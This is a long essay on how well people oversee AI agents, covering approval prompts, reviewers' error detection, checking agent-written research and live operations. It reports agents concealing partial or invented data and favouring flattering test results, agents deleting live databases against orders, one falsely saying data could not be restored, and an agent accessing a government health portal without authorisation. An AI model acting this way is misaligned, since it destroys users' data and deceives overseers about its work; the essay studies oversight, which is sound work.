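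Other studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 regular agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The prompts are also often poor. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

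Psychologists observed similar behaviour in aviation long before AI agents existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to overlook problems that a machine fails to flag and to follow its advice even when that advice is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public switched from their own answer to wrong advice from an AI in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. Training may explain some of that gap, but so may the way the academy selects its cadets.

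### Does a better prompt help?

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out why it is wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had earlier filled the file with raw invoice rows.

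They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
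| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last display, volunteers read in a single sentence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. They weren't told that this was a violation, so they still had to compare it with the instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Even with the best display, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert.

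A display like this could have helped the engineer. "Customers with a blank consent field will be recorded as having consented" is much harder to approve by accident than "copy customer table".

### What reviewers find in finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%.

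In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the compulsory tests, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. But many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in 30 of those they recognised it. One function added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't expose the fault, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and isn't. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

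A clearer view of the agent's steps may make people more confident in their judgement without improving it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology company judge answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. One display showed an ordinary trace with screenshots. The other also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. With the second display, they found errors faster (230 seconds instead of 271) but were more confident when they missed one (an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6).

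In an earlier round, different participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Hossain and colleagues cite similar findings from experiments in 2021 and 2023, in which explanations could increase overreliance unless they made an answer easier to verify.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. People do even worse when an attacker has manipulated the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the manipulation, and in some situations experts were easier to mislead than other participants.

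Reviewing was unreliable before AI was involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found, on average, two of eight weaknesses that researchers had put into a manuscript. In another trial, 68% of 203 reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. It would be unfair to hold human-reviewed agent work to a standard that human-reviewed human work has never met. Agent work differs in volume, since an agent can produce a paper's worth of analysis every hour.

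### Is a person in the loop enough?

Passi and Singh argue that organisations confuse the presence of a person with oversight. They divide effective oversight into four parts: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it does, controlling how it works, and intervening in time. Suppliers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. But a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. Those users become what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

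Their best example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team discovered the problem only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

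The strongest reply is that people are bad at catching an agent's mistakes, and that if an automated check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and people block 13.6%, taking most approvals away from people may be more useful than improving their working conditions. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, though users had chosen their own settings and may have differed in other ways. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

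The reply is convincing for single commands. Even with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 24% of unsafe requests, while the monitoring software behind that display detected 89% of violations in a separate test. However, both checks test whether an action is permitted or dangerous, so neither would have flagged the agent that used one fly, which did nothing forbidden. The automated check also does less well on realistic cases. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test, in all of which an agent had exceeded its instructions, mostly because it treated something the user had said as consent for more than the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

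Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in one laboratory, which is good for finding out how oversight fails but not how often. They propose making agents' work easier to follow, but in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a better display mainly made people more confident.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

An agent can ask for fewer, more important approvals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read plans, though some rejections will reflect preferences rather than mistakes. Automated checks can also reserve people's attention for the cases that need it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that with its automated checks, the agent interrupts the user in about 7% of chats. Going by the times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a person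 would spend 27 minutes on 100 ordinary prompts, but less than six on ten prompts that show the consequences. For the migration, the engineer might approve only the plan, the mapping of each field, the switch-over and the deletion. The mapping needs its own approval because the agent decides it after seeing the data, when the plan has already been approved.

Some evidence supports having the person take part in the work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that divided its work into steps they could inspect and change, and they found errors that a review at the end would have missed. Taking part uses up much of the time that delegation saves, so it makes most sense for the few decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

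An organisation can plant known errors in the work that reviewers receive and count how many they find. This measures the detection rate, which in Huang and colleagues' model determines whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer finds 11 of 20 planted errors (55%) and 22 real ones. The work then probably contained about 40 real errors, of which the reviewer missed 18. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the number missed could be anywhere from about 7 to 48. The estimate also holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the work.

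Feedback from such tests may also improve reviewing. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the rise. The effect of a single warning seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the result is a reason to repeat the tests but can't establish how often to do so.

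Independently recalculating a result doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), AI agents wrote the scripts and ran the experiments. The researchers fixed each plan in advance, tried every analysis script on cases with a known answer, and had software compare every number in the paper with the original logs. In the clinic study, a second analyst could estimate the effect of reminders from the raw records without seeing the agent's code, which would probably expose appointments counted twice. The same kind of check would not have exposed the agent that used one fly, because its final number was close to the right one.

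Other AI models can do some of the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of something the reader needed. Litvak did not count false alarms. But a panel of nine AI judges cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* was worth only about two independent judges, because the nine shared blind spots.

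In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in a paper that an agent had written. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the agent's records and an AI assistant that could search them, and found an average of 3.5. With four people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the first group's result suggests that publishing the code isn't enough to make a study checkable. The assistant also made mistakes, and withdrew one objection after a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

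Passi and Singh want organisations to treat review as part of the job and give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. The evidence for this is indirect. Participants in the Python study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but fixing a fault itself takes time. Several people told the same researchers that they check less when they are in a hurry. None of these experiments randomly gave some reviewers more time than others, which would be a fairly simple way to find out how much extra time helps. Until someone runs that experiment, an engineer who has to finish a migration before the old licence expires on Friday should at least not be the only person deciding whether it is ready.

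### Keeping the skill to check

Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but one would expect skill to help. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people apparently don't learn to check code by delegating it.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating routine work takes away the practice people need to step in when the machine fails. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were getting "rusty" because they generated everything with AI. That is a single remark, and the differences between beginners and experts don't show how fast an expert's skill declines. The problem may be worse for newcomers, who could end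 up reviewing work they have never learned to do.

An organisation can have people keep doing some tasks by hand to practise the skills that checking requires. The retailer's engineers, for example, might move a small database themselves every few months, including recovering it from a backup. This takes up some of the time that agents save, and the studies here don't establish how much practice is enough. Repeating the planted-error tests with the same reviewers would give some idea, because a falling detection rate would reveal the loss of skill before a real failure did.

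## What would justify handing over research?

AI companies now delegate a good deal of their own research to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In October the figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Both figures measure how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the 3.1 figure does not mean research goes three times as fast.

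A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November with estimates of how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs and serves models.

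### What the success rates leave out

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which would change the average even if the agents stayed the same. Researchers also can't use a success rate to decide which results to keep. An agent that fails at 54% of its tasks can still be useful if its failures are obvious, as when a program won't start, but it is much less useful if they look like valid findings. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, some of which might also be the hardest for people to check.

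More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the company's research priorities. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

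For someone deciding whether to rely on a result, how they would find out it was wrong matters more. This varies widely between kinds of research, which the table lists from easiest to hardest to check.

| Kind of work | How to check it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Run several independent proof checkers | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
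| Computation | Rerun the code on the original data, and test it on cases with a known answer | Whether the choice of data and method was sound |
| Claims from the literature | Open the cited sources and repeat the search | Whether the sources are good and support the conclusion |
| Physical experiments | Examine the raw measurements and repeat the experiment | Whether the measurements answer the question |
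| Judgement about what matters | Compare past choices with how they turned out | Nearly everything |

### Computer-checked proof

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. This lets people rely on a proof that none of them has read. For example, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude.

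The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published only nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each one:

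1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file, which contains the raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
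4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export file. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The checkers worked on the export file because it contains only data, whereas the original source could in principle have contained code that interfered with the check. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in one line of Lean by first adding an axiom that asserts it.

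Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. This would be a serious weakness in most audits, but it matters little here because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run. One of them finished checking the full proof in about 28 minutes.

The first criterion still needs people who understand the mathematics, because a proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement says what they had in mind. For numbers *s* with a real part above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

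ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann hypothesis is about an extension of this function to other values of *s*, where the sum does not converge. It states that the extended function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. In Lean every expression must have a value, and Mathlib gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If an agent defined the function by the sum alone, the function would be zero at *s* = 0.3, and the agent could "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. All the checkers would accept the proof because it would be valid, even though it would be about the wrong function.

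Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a peer-reviewed article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year earlier. Most new theorems have no formal statement published in advance, so someone has to read the statement and every new definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. It is safest if a person other than the prover writes the statement before the agent starts.

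Some mathematicians wait for a finished check before they release a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September Tristan Buckmaster published three results on the equations of fluid flow with Lean-verified proofs, but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Releasing results before such a check is finished is riskier. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign.

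### Do the authors understand the paper?

A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but not that anyone can explain why. According to KIberblick, nobody had yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when the Lean community certified it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test understanding directly. Its *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and that authors who do so will struggle to answer basic questions about their own papers. For the 2027 conference, the *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human, take responsibility for the paper and disclose substantive use of AI. Nobody may submit more than five papers.

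Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes, in which an author explains why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcame. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and give the talk personally, although AI may help with the slides. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

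A good talk is some evidence that the author understands the paper, but almost no evidence that the paper is correct. An author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. A live examination would be harder to fake, but STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Twenty minutes of questions on each paper would take 555 hours. The committee calls its policies experiments, and it won't announce its decisions on the papers until February 2027.

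### Computation that someone can rerun

Much empirical research consists of running code on data, and anyone with both can run it again. If the same number comes out, the agent did not invent it or copy it wrongly. But the data may still be unsuitable, or the agent may have tried many versions of the code and chosen the one with the most favorable result.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for such hidden flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. The researchers asked the systems to find the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, a task they had invented so that the systems couldn't know the answers from their training.

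One test checked whether systems peek at the answers. The researchers changed 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%, and any higher score would be suspicious. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 peeked. Agent Laboratory did score 71% in one run where the limit was 70%, but its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, it created its own data set to save time. Its papers mentioned neither decision. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented data in several runs and did not always disclose it.

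Both systems try several experiments and use an internal score to choose which one to report. To find out what drives that choice, Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies and reversed their test results, so that the study with the best training results now had the worst test results. The systems still favoured studies with high test results. Choosing this way makes the test an unfair measure, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

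The systems also chose benchmarks badly. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of cases, however the list was ordered. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. A reader of the finished paper would see only a few plausible benchmarks.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model decide whether a piece of research contained one of these flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The experiment did not test human reviewers, and both research systems are now old, but people who had the agent's records showed a similar advantage in the DiscoveryAgent experiment on planted errors. An organisation should therefore require the logs and code before using agent-written research, and still expect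 an automatic auditor to misjudge perhaps a quarter of it.

Newer agents still have problems with basic integrity. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives an agent a published scientific paper and asks it to carry out and write up a follow-up study. The original papers come from scientists with ties to US national laboratories, who also helped set the standards for judging the results. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, nine agents each attempted fifteen studies. An AI judge assessed every submission four times against three sets of criteria:

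- Integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the recorded output and whether the code does what the paper describes.
- Completeness of the paper and its supporting files.
- Quality, meaning whether the work meets the standard that a scientist in the field would expect.

Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed on integrity and none passed all three. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) adds that only three of the nine agents had any submission that passed on integrity. So 21 of those three agents' 45 submissions passed, and all 90 from the other six failed. A buyer who knew only the overall pass rate of 16% would underrate some agents and greatly overrate the rest.

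A submission fails if it misses a single criterion, so its main finding may still be correct. The verdicts also come from an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

*Beyond fabrication* draws attention to misattributed numbers, which can be harder to spot than invented ones. In the clinic study, the agent might report an 18% effect for all patients when the figure in its output was for patients under 40. A reader who searched the output for "18%" would find it and might look no further. The link from a claim to its evidence therefore has to identify the group of patients as well as the number.

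### Claims from the literature and conclusions from them

An agent can get its data and its sources right and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The paper describes a research agent of the same name from Edison Scientific. In a run of up to 12 hours, the agent reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites either a publication or the code behind it.

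The developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or citations. They accepted a statement if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Statements | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
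| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Hiding the original code makes this a strong check, because a plausible-looking script couldn't persuade the experts. But with only 19 interpretations, the true share could be from about 34% to 80%. The developers ran the study themselves and didn't test their claim that the three reports are representative. The system is also a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The difference between the types of statement is more likely to last, since interpretations depend on other statements that may be wrong. If a conclusion needs two data results and one claim from the literature, and errors are independent, all three are right only 0.855² × 0.821 ≈ 60% of the time.

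Kosmos drew one conclusion that went too far in an otherwise successful analysis. It analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and its estimates almost exactly matched those of a human team that had not yet published. It agreed with the team that the brain was recycling certain building blocks of DNA and RNA, but then ruled out that the brain was also making them from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment and not how fast the brain was producing it. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the problem, because finding it required knowing what kind of data the conclusion needed.

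The reader has to check that each cited source exists, that it supports the claim, and that the agent didn't overlook other sources that contradict it. OpenAI warned that its older model GPT-5 could invent plausible citations. These are fairly easy to catch by looking them up. Singha Roy and colleagues found that overstatement is common, and it is harder to catch because the reader has to open the source and find the passage.

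### Physical experiments

A log can contain the instructions an agent sent to a laboratory and the readings that came back, but it can't establish that nobody swapped two samples or that the sensor was accurate. In some systems, people still do the laboratory work. For example, Luo and colleagues mention Robin, an agent that proposes possible drugs for human researchers to test.

Before relying on such results, an organisation would want the raw instrument data and control samples whose results it knew in advance. For important findings, it would also want another laboratory to repeat the experiment without seeing the agent's conclusion. Repeating an experiment can cost as much as the original work, so delegation saves less here than in mathematics.

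Some claims that an agent reaches by computation still need to be tested by experiment. For example, the agent Kosmos found statistical evidence that high blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. Even a perfect audit of the code wouldn't show whether raising SOD2 helps patients, because researchers have to raise it and observe the effect to find out.

### Judgement about what matters

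No checker can certify that a research question was worth asking. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI interviewed researchers about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These accounts are useful, but nobody has counted how many of the agent's other ideas wasted time.

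A research organisation could collect better evidence by mixing agents' proposals with its researchers' own, hiding who wrote each one, and tracking the results. It would also have to fund a few proposals that the reviewers disliked, because otherwise it could not tell whether the agents have good ideas that people miss. Such a comparison could take years and would include few projects, so for now it makes more sense to let agents suggest directions and have people choose between them.

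### What to check in the clinic study

In the clinic study, an agent concluded from three years of records and eleven earlier studies that text-message reminders cut missed appointments by 18%. The analyst has to decide what to rerun, what to sample and what the agent must disclose.

The analyst should rerun the agent's script on the original records in a fresh copy of the software. If the result isn't 18%, the figure came from somewhere else. They should also count the rows before and after the script joins two tables. If 300,000 appointments go in and 312,000 come out, the script has probably counted some twice.

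Next, the analyst can test the script on data with a known answer. They can randomly shuffle the records of which appointments received a reminder, which removes any real effect from the data. The average result over many shuffles should then be close to zero. If the script still finds a benefit, it contains a mistake. A result near zero doesn't rule out every problem with the study, because patients who receive reminders may differ from the others in the real data.

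Before the run, the analyst can also set aside one of the three years of data and give the agent the other two. Once the agent has settled on its method, the analyst runs the script a single time on the year set aside. If the agent picked the most flattering of six statistical models, the effect will probably shrink on the new data. This only works if the agent never sees that year and the analyst doesn't keep adjusting the method until the result looks better.

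**Sample.** The analyst can read all eleven studies. This takes less than three hours at 15 minutes per paper, the reading time that Mitchener and colleagues assume. If a report has hundreds of citations, the analyst should read every source that the main conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest. If 18% of the literature claims were wrong, as in the Kosmos reports, a random sample of ten claims would include at least one error 86% of the time.

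The analyst can check for missing studies by repeating the search with a different tool. Suppose the second search finds ten relevant studies, including eight of the agent's eleven. If it found the same share (8/11) of all relevant studies, there are 10 × 11/8 ≈ 14 in total, and the agent missed about three. The real total is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the best-known studies.

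The agent should list every group of patients it left out, because leaving them out can change what the figure means. Suppose patients with a mobile number miss 10% of their appointments without reminders and 8.2% with them, which is the reported fall of 18%. A fifth of all appointments belong to patients with no mobile number, who miss 15% either way. Across all patients, the share of missed appointments then falls from 11% to about 9.6%, a reduction of 13%. An authority that budgeted for 18% would get a smaller reduction than it planned for, even though the agent's arithmetic was right.

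The agent should also disclose every model it tried, with the results. Trying six models gives it more chances to find an effect by luck, just as testing many release rules gives a bad one more chances to pass. The results also help the analyst judge the headline estimate. If the six estimates were 4%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 13% and 18%, few analysts would choose 18% as the headline. The analyst can check the agent's list against the trace, which should include every model it ran.

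The agent should report failed searches, any use of partial data and any change to the question, such as counting late cancellations as missed appointments.

The number of these checks worth doing depends on how the authority will use the figure. Rerunning the script and reading the list of exclusions may be enough if the 18% only helps decide whether to look into reminders further. Before paying for reminders in every clinic, the authority could test them directly by sending them to a random half of eligible patients. If patients miss 10% of appointments without reminders and 8.2% with them, a trial with about 4,000 patients in each group, with one appointment each, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An authority with 300,000 appointments on record could probably run that trial within a few months, and the result would not depend on the agent's choices about the old data.

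## What would justify handing over operations?

The analyst in the clinic study can keep testing the 18% figure for weeks, because it does no harm until somebody acts on it. There is rarely time for that in operations, because an agent's change to a live system takes effect at once. Customers and other programs respond to the change, and some of the consequences are permanent, so a reviewer who finds a mistake the next morning may be unable to undo it.

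Even reversible changes get harder to reverse over time. An hour after the database migration, the retailer could return to the old database and re-enter a few orders by hand, but after a week it would have to merge a week of orders or lose them. The engineer therefore has to establish more before each step than the analyst does, or arrange the work so that a bad step does little damage. Limiting the damage would have worked better in two failures that the victims described in detail.

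### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder posted about 30 hours later, describes how it happened. The agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a version of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed for this, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file.

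Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for every other operation at Railway, the company that hosted the database, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so the next morning rental companies had no booking records for the customers at their counters. Railway took two days to recover the data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

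Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available, whereas Crane wrote that there were none. Abdelwahab also explains that Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, which Crane did not know when he posted. Both companies have a reputation to protect, but they agree on the main point, that the token gave far more access than its purpose required. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

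More transparency about the agent's steps would probably not have saved the data. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was at his computer during the deletion and began to realise something was wrong when he got texts on his phone about failing systems. A complete trace would have explained the deletion afterwards. Crane didn't know what the token could do, and says he would never have stored it if he had. He could have acted on that information before the run began.

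The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if this one is right, asking Crane first would have prevented the loss.

In the second case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway, after some database queries came back empty. It could reach the live data because development and the live app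 shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. That was false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). A separate database would have prevented the deletion, whereas an honest report would only have spared him some alarm.

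| Safeguard | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test systems only | Prevents the deletion, if no broader token is within reach | Prevents the deletion |
| Confirmation by a person before any deletion | Gives someone a chance to refuse | Gives someone a chance to refuse |
| Delayed deletion, or a backup held elsewhere | Makes recovery quick | Makes recovery quick |
| A live view of the agent's steps | Leaves seconds to react | Helps only if the viewer knows the database is live |
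| A complete trace | Explains the loss afterwards | Explains the loss afterwards |

Both suppliers changed their systems in line with the upper rows. Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. Replit's agent can no longer modify a live database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Some risk remains, because Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one when the user publishes. If the user overlooks a prompt to confirm that a column was only renamed, the data in that column is lost. But the risk is now mostly in publishing, which the user has to approve and can rehearse on a copy.

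Permissions help less when the task itself is to change live systems. Fortune (2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the real system as safe to delete and erased a database containing years of course data. Grigorev restored it with help from Amazon's support staff, and later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes. Reading a list of planned deletions before anything ran might have exposed the mistake.

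These cases became known because they went badly, so they say nothing about how often agents delete databases.

### Agents that exceed their access

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The portal's owner had delegated nothing to the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it accessed the portal after failing to get non-public data from one government body.

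At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files, but that the government did not believe it had reached personal information. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting it unacceptable.

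The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, and e-mailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Finding one breach in a review of billions of runs is a success for auditing, but for 83 days the agency did not know that its portal had a weakness. A list of sites the agent was allowed to contact could have stopped the attempt.

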